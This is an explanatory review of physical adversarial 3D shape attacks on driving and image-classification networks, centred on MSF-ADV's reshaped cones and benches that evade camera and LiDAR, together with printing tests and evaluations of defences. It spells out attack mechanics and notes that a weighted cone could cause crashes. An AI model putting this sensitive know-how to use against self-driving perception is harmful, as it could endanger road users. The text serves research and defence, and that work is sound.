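Colour errors should matter less for a shape attack than for a painted one. If the plastic is 10 percent darker than planned, every face of a plain object darkens by the same factor, so the contrast between any two faces is unchanged. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* argues more broadly that adversarial shapes withstand changes in lighting and cameras better than textures do. That seems reasonable for the flat white silhouettes in its experiments, because an outline stays in place when the light changes. It is less convincing for a mesh attack that works through shading, because shading depends on the position of the lamp.

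The camera then adjusts the exposure and colour balance, reduces noise and compresses the file. A phone may also brighten shadows, weakening the contrast the attack created. Shrinking the photograph for the network removes more detail. If a 20 cm object is 200 pixels long in the final image, each pixel covers about 1 mm, and finer details blur together. The background also changes, which especially affects a classifier because it processes the whole picture.

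Attackers use expectation over transformation to prepare for some of these changes. Athalye and colleagues included printing among the random variations for their turtle, and Huang and colleagues varied the pose, distance, viewpoint, contrast and blur. This works only for effects that the attacker's software can simulate, so an attacker whose renderer draws only matte surfaces can't prepare a mesh for gloss.

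### A displacement in millimetres

Liu and colleagues limited movement along each axis to 0.002 units, a distance whose physical size depends on how they scaled the model. Their models ran from −1 to 1, so the longest side was two units. On a 20 cm print, one unit is 10 cm and the limit is 0.2 mm. If the longest side had been one unit, the limit would have been 0.4 mm.

A movement of 0.2 mm is about the thickness of one layer from a desktop printer, and smaller than the 0.38 mm precision of the printer used for the best-known shape attack on road objects, described below. On a ball 20 cm across with 10,000 vertices, the triangles are about 3.3 mm high. Raising one corner by 0.2 mm tilts a triangle by about 3.5 degrees, but a 0.38 mm printing error at that corner would tilt it by about 6.6 degrees, which could hide the attack.

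Shading depends on differences between neighbouring vertices, so some printing errors don't affect it. For example, a print that is 1 percent too large all over keeps the same face angles. To help the adversarial changes survive printing, an attacker can use a finer printer or make a bigger object. A limit of 0.1 percent of the object's length allows 2 mm of movement on a 2-metre object. The attacker can also move the vertices further, but people may notice.

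### Hiding a cone from two sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used larger movements. Their attack, MSF-ADV, reshapes an object so that a self-driving car's camera and LiDAR both miss it. They ruled out stickers, which barely affect LiDAR, and kept the object's original colours because altered ones would be easier to notice and harder to print accurately.

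The attack targets the detectors in two open-source driving systems, Autoware.AI and Baidu's Apollo. Both systems run separate networks on the camera and LiDAR data and combine the results using fixed rules. These rules have no useful gradient, so the attack minimizes the sum of the two networks' confidence scores. If neither network detects the object, the combined result will not include it, whatever the rules are.

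The attack adds the displacement smoothness penalty from *MeshAdv* and a small penalty for the lowest point sinking into the road. After each step, it pulls back any vertex that has moved more than 2 cm along an axis. It also averages the loss over random distances, sideways shifts and turns of up to 5 degrees.

#### Simulating the camera and LiDAR

Neural Mesh Renderer draws the mesh into a recorded photograph, and the program simulates the LiDAR points by tracing rays, much as Tu and colleagues did for their rooftop object. Because the positions of the two sensors are known, the object appears in the same place in both the photograph and the LiDAR data.

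The LiDAR networks need one more step. They divide space into cells and use properties such as the number of points in each cell or their average height. Moving a point within a cell doesn't change the count, but crossing a boundary changes it all at once, just as an outline changes a pixel's colour when it reaches the pixel's centre. MSF-ADV replaces this jump with a steep curve. Along one axis, the degree to which a point at u belongs to a cell of width W centred on c is

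m = ½ [1 − tanh(μ(|u − c| − W/2))]

The program multiplies the values for the three axes. With μ = 100 and distances in metres, a point 1 cm inside the boundary has a value of 0.88 and a point 1 cm outside has 0.12. The attacker therefore gets a gradient near the boundary, while points well inside a cell still count almost fully. In a test on 20 scenes, the success rate was 100 percent with μ = 100, 75 percent with μ = 10 and 60 percent with μ = 1,000.

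#### Results in recorded scenes

Cao and colleagues tested a traffic cone 1 metre high, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. They placed each object 7 metres ahead of the vehicle in 100 KITTI scenes where the system had found the unaltered version. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object.

| LiDAR network | Camera network | Object | Success |
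|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | Traffic cone | 100% |
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | Toy car | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLOv3 | Bench | 100% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLOv3 | Toy car | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | Traffic cone | 100% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | Toy car | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLOv3 | Bench | 100% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLOv3 | Toy car | 97% |

The attack moved vertices nearly as far as the limits allowed. For the cone, the distances along the three axes added up to an average of 5.92 cm per vertex, out of a possible 6 cm. The attack succeeded against the newer Apollo networks 93 percent of the time with a limit of 1 cm per axis, and 76 percent of the time with a limit of 0.5 cm.

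Cao and colleagues also moved the vertices at random by about the same average distance. This hid the cone in only 8 percent of scenes, so the direction of the movements mattered. A genetic algorithm, which searches without gradients, hid the cone in 9 percent of scenes after 2,000 attempts per scene, though it moved the vertices about half as far on average.

These results contain some evidence about the camera alone. Every successful attack fooled both sensors, so the camera network must have missed the altered cone in all 100 scenes. But an unaltered cone counted as found if either sensor found it, so the camera may have missed some of those too. For the same reason, the camera could have missed far more than 8 percent of the randomly dented control cones while LiDAR still found them.

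The attack apparently also optimized a separate mesh for each scene. The version adapted by Cui and colleagues had to find one shape for many scenes, which is harder.

Distance had little effect. Over random positions 5 to 35 metres ahead, the cone evaded both sensors about 96 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent when the attack didn't average over positions. The car always approached from nearly the same direction, so the test varied the cone's apparent size much more than the viewpoint. At 35 metres, a cone 1 metre high is only about 20 pixels tall in a KITTI image, so it is hard to judge how much the new shape contributed without the detection rate for a normal cone at that distance.

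#### Would people notice?

Cao and colleagues surveyed 105 drivers to find out whether the adversarial cone looked suspicious. The drivers saw street images containing a normal cone, the adversarial cone or one of two cones with ordinary damage. About 60 percent accepted the adversarial cone as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the normal one. When asked which shape looked most abnormal, they chose the adversarial cone least often.

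This is better evidence of whether people notice the change than the *MeshAdv* study, where participants only had to identify the object. Still, about 40 percent rejected even the normal cone, perhaps because it looked pasted into the photograph. Poor rendering could have made all four cones look odd and hidden smaller differences between them. The drivers also judged the cones in a street scene rather than inspecting printed ones up close.

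#### Making the mesh printable

Before printing, Cao and colleagues checked the altered cones with PreForm, a commercial program that determines whether a 3D printer can make a model. It accepted all of them, and all were closed surfaces. The smoothness penalty made a large difference to how tangled they were:

| Method | Faces that cut through others | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing or simplification | 88.73% | 100% |
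| Smoothness penalty | 14.43% | 100% |
| Mesh simplification | 38.96% | 90% |
| Both | 0.46% | 92% |

The penalty did not weaken the attack here. With the penalty, the average curvature was 0.69, close to the normal cone's 0.72. Simplifying the mesh afterwards removed most of the remaining intersections but also disturbed the optimized shape. PreForm accepted even the models in which most faces intersected, so passing its check doesn't guarantee that the printed surface matches the mesh that fooled the network.

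### A cube on a road and a cone on a table

The first print was a cube 75 cm across. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR past it on a quiet road, recording it from the front and the left. The older Apollo LiDAR network missed it in 107 of 108 frames. It found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames.

This shows that the printed object could evade a real LiDAR sensor, but the control was a box rather than an unaltered print. *Demo* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the adversarial cube as a "strange-looking rock", so it differed from the box by more than a few subtle dents. A randomly misshapen cube of the same material would have been a better comparison. The published count also covers only LiDAR, because the researchers lost access to the car before running the full camera test. The website for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* describes a video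 from this setup in which neither sensor ever detected the cube, but it gives no camera count. A camera network may not have a category for a plain box or a rock anyway.

#### The miniature road

For a test with both sensors, Cao and colleagues built a small road in their laboratory at a scale of 1 to 6.67. They printed an aerial picture of a road on sheets of paper and placed a normal or an altered cone, about 15 cm tall, on it. They took photographs with an iPhone 8 Plus and measured points with a real LiDAR sensor, then scaled the points up to road size before giving them to the network.

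The 2 cm limit becomes 3 mm at this scale, about eight times the printer's precision of 0.38 mm, so the printer could reproduce most of the intended shape. It could not do so for a 20 cm print with displacements of 0.2 mm. Relative to the object's size, the 3 mm limit is 20 times as large as the one Liu and colleagues used.

Both cones were tested at the same 20 random positions, about 45 cm from the sensors, which corresponds to 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road. The altered cone was optimized against the newer Apollo networks, so the last column tests transfer to a different LiDAR network.

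| Result | Apollo 5.5 LiDAR and camera | Apollo 2.5 LiDAR, Apollo 5.5 camera |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cone found | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Altered cone missed by both sensors | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Missed where the normal cone was found | 18 of 19 | 14 of 16 |

Cao and colleagues don't report separate results for the camera, but the table puts some limits on them. Both columns use the same camera network. It must have missed the altered cone in at least 18 of the 20 positions, because both sensors missed it there. Assuming that a detection by either sensor counted, as in their other tests, the network found the normal cone in at most 16 positions, and possibly far fewer, because LiDAR may have made many of those detections.

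On the website, they add that in a video with moving sensors, the normal cone "can generally be detected by both camera and LiDAR", while neither sensor ever detected the altered one. This suggests that the new shape hid the cone from the camera. The evidence still comes from a single pair of prints, photographed in one laboratory at one short distance. They also chose the part of the road where the networks detected the normal cone most reliably, which makes the comparison between the two cones clearer. However, they optimized the altered cone using a background recorded in that setup, which makes the attack easier than it would be on an unfamiliar road.

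The small scale probably makes the attack harder in one way and easier in another. A printing error of 0.38 mm is equivalent to 2.5 mm on a full-sized cone, so a larger print could be more accurate. But testing indoors with a phone less than half a metre away avoids sun, rain, dirt and motion blur.

### Crashes in a simulator

Cao and colleagues tested the cone in LGSVL, a driving simulator built on a game engine, because sending a real self-driving car towards it would have been expensive and dangerous. In the simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h along a single-lane road with a cone in the middle. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone in all 100.

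Neither sensor's network detected the altered cone in any frame. The camera network's failure is notable because the simulator used a different renderer from the attack, and shape attacks often weaken when the renderer changes. But all the runs used the same road and cone, and the car's path varied only slightly. The 100 percent crash rate therefore shows that the failure was repeatable in this scene, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed on other roads.

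The clearest camera-only demonstration also comes from this simulator. The 2020 demonstration *3D Adversarial Object against MSF-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* ran Apollo with only its camera-based detector. The car stopped for the normal cone and drove into the altered one. The demonstration includes one video of each case but no success rate.

A crash with an ordinary cone would do little damage, but an attacker could fill the cone with stone or metal, or scatter nails behind it. By May 2021, the researchers had warned 31 companies working on self-driving cars, and 19 had replied. Most of those 19 were still investigating whether the attack affected them.

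### Coloured prints filmed with a phone

The largest test of printed objects against image classifiers comes from TT3D, the attack that changes colour and shape together. Huang and colleagues printed 20 objects, 10 built to fool ResNet-101 and 10 built to fool DenseNet-121. Before printing, they converted the colours stored in the radiance field into an ordinary texture by flattening each object's surface into an image. They used a J850 Digital Anatomy printer, a professional colour machine that prints layers well under a tenth of a millimetre thick.

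They placed each object on a surface and slowly filmed all the way around it with a phone, leaving out the underside. Each video lasted about 20 seconds and provided 200 frames. They repeated this with three backgrounds, although the attack had used only a white one. A frame counted as a success if the network gave the attacker's chosen label. The last column averages the success rates on ten networks that the attack hadn't used.

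| Surrogate | Background | On the surrogate | Average of ten other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 1 | 81.30% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 76.45% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 3 | 91.55% | 59.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | 79.30% | 32.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2 | 83.25% | 39.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 3 | 84.50% | 42.2% |

Averaged over the backgrounds, the prints succeeded in 83 percent of frames on ResNet-101 and 82 percent on DenseNet-121. The rates for 100 rendered objects were 89 and 97 percent. On other networks, the prints' success rate was 13 to 14 percentage points lower than the renders'. These differences don't measure the effect of printing alone, because Huang and colleagues printed only a few objects, which may have been easier or harder than average.

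The background had a large effect on the success rate for some networks. Prints built to fool ResNet-101 produced the chosen label on ResNet-50 in 42 percent of frames with the second background and 85 percent with the third. Each success rate in the table covers 2,000 frames but only 10 objects. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of frames makes the result look more precise than it is.

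Every print that Huang and colleagues report had both new colours and new vertex positions, so these tests don't measure the effect of shape alone. In their rendered tests, colour accounted for most of the attack's success.

They also report no unaltered prints. This is a minor gap for the attack as a whole, since a normal loaf of bread is unlikely to be labelled a stove in 80 percent of frames by chance. It matters more for judging the effect of printing, because slightly wrong colours or an unfamiliar plastic surface could make an object harder to recognise even without an attack. Printing four versions of each object (unaltered, with new colours only, with a new shape only, and with both) would separate these effects.

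### A plain print for an image classifier

No published test seems to have had an image classifier label photographs of a single-colour print whose shape alone is adversarial, with an unaltered print as the control. Xiao and colleagues reported only rendered images for *MeshAdv*. Liu and colleagues photographed real objects, but these were ordinary oranges used to test a defence. The closest test for detectors is the one with the miniature cones. It included an unaltered print, but the paper doesn't state whether the two prints had the same colour and finish, and its results are for the camera and LiDAR together.

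Other physical attacks also mostly use colour against cameras and shape against LiDAR. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reviews earlier attacks and lists the painted turtle and several vehicle camouflage patterns for ordinary cameras, but printed adversarial shapes only for LiDAR. Newer experiments still usually change colour. When *Tex3D* tested its altered textures on real objects, robots failed at about 67 percent of tasks, compared with 41 to 51 percent for ordinary flat patches.

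A test of shape alone would not need expensive equipment. A desktop 3D printer could make a normal object, an adversarial one and one with random dents of the same depth, all in the same matte plastic. The object would have to be large enough, or the displacements deep enough, for the printer to reproduce them. A phone could then film all three from the same positions under the same lamp. For detectors, the photographs of the miniature cones may already give part of the answer. Running the camera network on them without the LiDAR data would show how often it found each cone.

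## Tests of defences

One way to protect a neural network is adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial objects with the correct labels. Hull and colleagues name robust defences as a priority for research on attacks through differentiable rendering, but few of the groups that reshaped meshes tested a defence.

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max L(F(x̃; θ), y) ]

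F is the detector, y is the correct set of boxes, L is the ordinary training loss and E is the average over recordings. The maximum is over every alteration x̃ that the attacker may make to a recording. Finding this maximum is the attack, and the defender has to repeat it throughout training because a mesh that fooled the detector earlier may not fool it after its weights change.

Building a new adversarial example for every training update is practical with pixel attacks, since a few steps usually produce a strong one. A mesh attack needs far more steps, and each one includes rendering the object. If a detector needs 100,000 training updates and a strong mesh takes 1,000 steps, building a new mesh for every update would take 100 million rounds of rendering and backpropagation.

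### One mesh that keeps changing

Tu and colleagues avoided most of this computation when they defended a camera-and-LiDAR detector against their rooftop mesh. They kept a single mesh throughout training and alternated five updates to it with one to the detector. Each set of five started from the mesh the previous set had produced, so the small improvements added up. In the example above, this would take 500,000 mesh updates instead of 100 million.

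The shortcut suits their attack, which already looks for one mesh that hides every vehicle. It would suit an attack like *MeshAdv* less well, because *MeshAdv* builds a new mesh for each picture. The detector also trains against only one mesh at a time, so it could lose its resistance to earlier shapes as the mesh changes.

Tu and colleagues then added feature denoising to the part of the network that processes images. After each block of layers, an extra step replaces the features at every position with a weighted average over all positions:

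yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of features at position j, and the weight wᵢⱼ is larger when the features at i and j are similar. The averaging tends to cancel the small, irregular disturbances that adversarial inputs often cause inside a network.

The table gives results on XENITH, the larger of the two driving datasets. The last column counts attacks that hid the vehicle, created a phantom, or did both.

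| Defence | Vehicle missed | Any error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 49.8% |
| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Adversarial training | 7.8% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial training and denoising | 3.6% | 10.8% |

Average precision on unaltered recordings fell only slightly, by about half a point with adversarial training and from 84.6 to 84.0 percent with both methods. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, had almost no effect. Tu and colleagues suspect that a mesh that has to work in many poses doesn't depend on fine detail.

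The researchers don't say in the paper's main text whether they optimized a new mesh against each detector after training it. If they reused a mesh from before or during training, the defence might look stronger than it is. They also warn that adversarial training may not protect against kinds of attack that weren't used in training. Their attack changed the mesh's colour as well as its shape, so a detector could have achieved these results largely by learning to ignore odd colours.

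### Why phantoms remained

The two defences together cut the rate of missed vehicles by 92 percent, but the share of attacks that created a phantom fell only from 11.8 to 7.5 percent. Under attack, the defended detector missed fewer vehicles than the original detector did with a random mesh on the roof, but it produced more phantoms.

The network misses a vehicle mainly because of misleading features, which training can teach it to discount. Phantoms far from the mesh also depend on the errors in matching image features to LiDAR points described earlier. Tu and colleagues give two reasons for these errors. The network computes each feature from a wide area of the image, so the mesh affects features well beyond its own outline. The sensors also record at different times, because a camera captures the whole scene at once while a LiDAR sweeps across it.

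The timing error can be large enough to matter. A LiDAR sensor that spins ten times a second takes 25 milliseconds to sweep a 90-degree camera view. If the car is turning at 20 degrees a second, it rotates half a degree in that time, which equals around 10 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide.

Adversarial training doesn't correct these errors. Tu and colleagues argue that the part of the detector that combines the sensor data must account for geometry and timing. However, they report a single phantom rate for all distances, which doesn't show how many of the remaining phantoms were far away.

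### Defending against reshaped cones and benches

Cao and colleagues tested defences against MSF-ADV, their shape-only attack, so their results are better evidence about defending against changes in shape. Because the attack has to fool both the camera and LiDAR networks, protecting either one is enough to stop it.

#### Filtering the input

Four of the defences alter the sensor data and need no retraining:

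| Defence | What it does | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds values to between 32 levels and 2 | Camera and LiDAR |
| Median smoothing | Replaces each value with the median of its neighbours | Camera and LiDAR |
| JPEG compression | Discards fine image detail | Camera |
| Autoencoder | Compresses and rebuilds the image with a small network | Camera |

Filtering could disturb an attack that works through shading. In the example at the start, tilting a face lowered its shade from 0.65 to 0.54. On a white surface, rounding to 4 levels makes these two values identical, though rounding to 32 does not. Median smoothing removes a dark patch that fills less than half of the filter's window. At 7 metres, a cone 1 metre high is about 100 pixels tall in a KITTI image, so a 5-pixel window covers about 5 cm of it.

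The same filters also remove details that the networks need. As Cao and colleagues strengthened each filter, the attack eventually became more successful, because the networks could no longer detect even a normal cone. Median smoothing worked best, cutting the attack's success rate from 100 to 66 percent without reducing detection of the normal cone.

The attacker did not adapt to any of these filters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can defeat all four, and leave such tests to future work. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could include it in the optimization loop, between the renderer and the network. Rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can treat it as if it left the image unchanged during backpropagation. The 66 percent is therefore probably a lower bound on what a well-informed attacker would achieve.

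#### Retraining the camera network

Cao and colleagues could retrain only YOLOv3, because Apollo's developers had not released their training data. They mixed renders of adversarial benches into the training images, and labelled each one with the detector's output for a normal bench rendered in the same place.

This training reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 69 percent. The network still found every unaltered bench, but its mean average precision on the ordinary test set fell from 44 to 32 percent. A drop of more than a quarter would be a serious drawback in a driving system, and testing only on unaltered benches would not have revealed it.

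Only the camera network had changed, so YOLOv3 presumably detected the reshaped bench in most of the 31 percent of cases where the attack failed. This seems to be the closest existing evidence that training can help a camera network recognise an adversarial shape, but the experiment had no control. Rendering normal or randomly dented benches into the training pictures might have helped as much. Liu and colleagues included a random control when they tested augmentation with adversarial lighting. On real photographs of oranges, accuracy was 65.8 percent after training with adversarial lighting, 40.4 percent with random lighting and 4.6 percent with neither. They ran no equivalent test for shape.

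Cao and colleagues also tried adversarial training, but it barely worked, and the attack still succeeded 95 percent of the time. To save computation, they restarted the mesh from a random state at each training step and updated it only twice. They suspect that two updates were too few to produce a strong attack. However, their appendix suggests that they made the meshes for augmented training in the same way, and that training was more successful. If so, the small number of updates can't be the whole explanation.

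Keeping one mesh throughout, as Tu and colleagues did, might have worked better. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because MSF-ADV can tailor a shape to a single scene, whereas the rooftop mesh has to work in every scene. Cao and colleagues don't say whether they optimized new benches against the retrained networks, so it is unclear, as in the rooftop study, whether the attack was adapted to the defence.

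#### Guarantees and extra sensors

Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the network's prediction. Cao and colleagues did not test any, because existing guarantees cover only small changes to pixels. They give the example of a limit of 0.5 on ImageNet pictures, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 0.03 exceeds that limit, and reshaping an object changes far more of the picture.

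They also suggest adding radar, or more cameras in different positions, but did not test either. Radar signals also depend on shape, so an attacker might fool all three kinds of sensor with one object. Extra cameras would see the object from new viewpoints, where altered shapes are less effective. Two cameras 1.5 metres apart see an object 7 metres ahead from directions that differ by about 12 degrees. However, the cameras' positions are fixed, so an attacker who knows them can optimize the shape for both.

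### Moving the camera

A robot can choose its own viewpoints, which makes them harder for an attacker to predict. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey of the risks to robots that navigate by sight, calls this active defence. It contrasts this with passive defences, such as detecting a suspicious patch in a single image and removing it.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, present a system called REIN-EAD that works in a loop:

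1. A perception network combines the current image with a summary of the earlier ones and predicts a label.
2. A second network uses the updated summary to decide how to move the camera.
3. The camera takes another image, and the loop repeats.

During training, the movement network receives a reward after each step:

r = L(previous prediction) − 0.95 × L(new prediction)

L is the prediction loss, so the reward for a movement is larger if the new image makes the prediction more accurate. If the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.7, the reward is about 1.6. The system learns by trial and error and doesn't need a differentiable renderer for the camera's movements.

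Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 1,192 scanned objects from 176 categories. The camera could move up to 90 degrees to either side and from level to directly overhead. The attacks placed a patch on each object that covered 20 percent of its bounding box, as seen from the front. One attack is called MeshAdv, but it changes only the texture, not the vertices. None of the paper's tests used altered geometry.

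The table compares REIN-EAD with three passive defences. The last column gives the success of an attack adapted to each defence.

| Defence | Normal accuracy | Patch built for one view | Patch built for many views | Adapted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 100% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Local smoothing | 85.9% | 18.4% | 64.6% | 93.5% |
| Patch removal (PatchZero) | 88.0% | 5.3% | 7.5% | 80.7% |
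| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 6.6% | 7.3% | 59.8% |
| REIN-EAD | 88.9% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 29.0% |

Yang and colleagues got the best results in every column with no loss of normal accuracy, but adapting the attack still raised its success almost sevenfold. The adaptation was based on random camera movements, not the ones REIN-EAD would make, so a stronger attack may exist. Local smoothing, a relative of the median filter, protected less well once the attack was adapted, which suggests that the unadapted tests of MSF-ADV can establish little.

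In a separate test on face recognition, moving the camera at random cut the success rate of a patch built for one view from 100 to 4 percent. For a patch optimized for viewpoints up to 15 degrees to either side, random movement alone cut the rate only from 98 to 77 percent, while REIN-EAD cut it to 7 percent.

Shape attacks should follow a similar pattern. The shapes Liu and colleagues altered for one or five views almost never fooled the network from other views, so even random camera movement would probably defeat them. An attacker who expected the camera to move would optimize over a range of views. Xiao and colleagues did this with much more success, at least within a narrow arc. Moving the camera would then help only if it left that arc or the network combined the views well.

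Altered geometry could also be harder for REIN-EAD to handle than a patch. A patch on the front of an object is almost out of sight after a quarter turn, so the camera gets a clean view, but an attacker who reshapes the whole surface leaves no clean side. Yang and colleagues found that the system can fail when a patch hides an object's most distinctive part. When a patch covered a green doll's face, the system kept classifying the doll as broccoli however the camera moved.

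Cars have less freedom to change their viewpoint. In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues let the camera swing up to 60 degrees to either side of a vehicle, but a car approaching an obstacle in its own lane can't do that. If a cone stands 30 cm to one side of the camera's path, its direction from the camera changes by only about 3 degrees as the car approaches from 35 metres away to 5. The view changes substantially only when the car has almost reached the cone.
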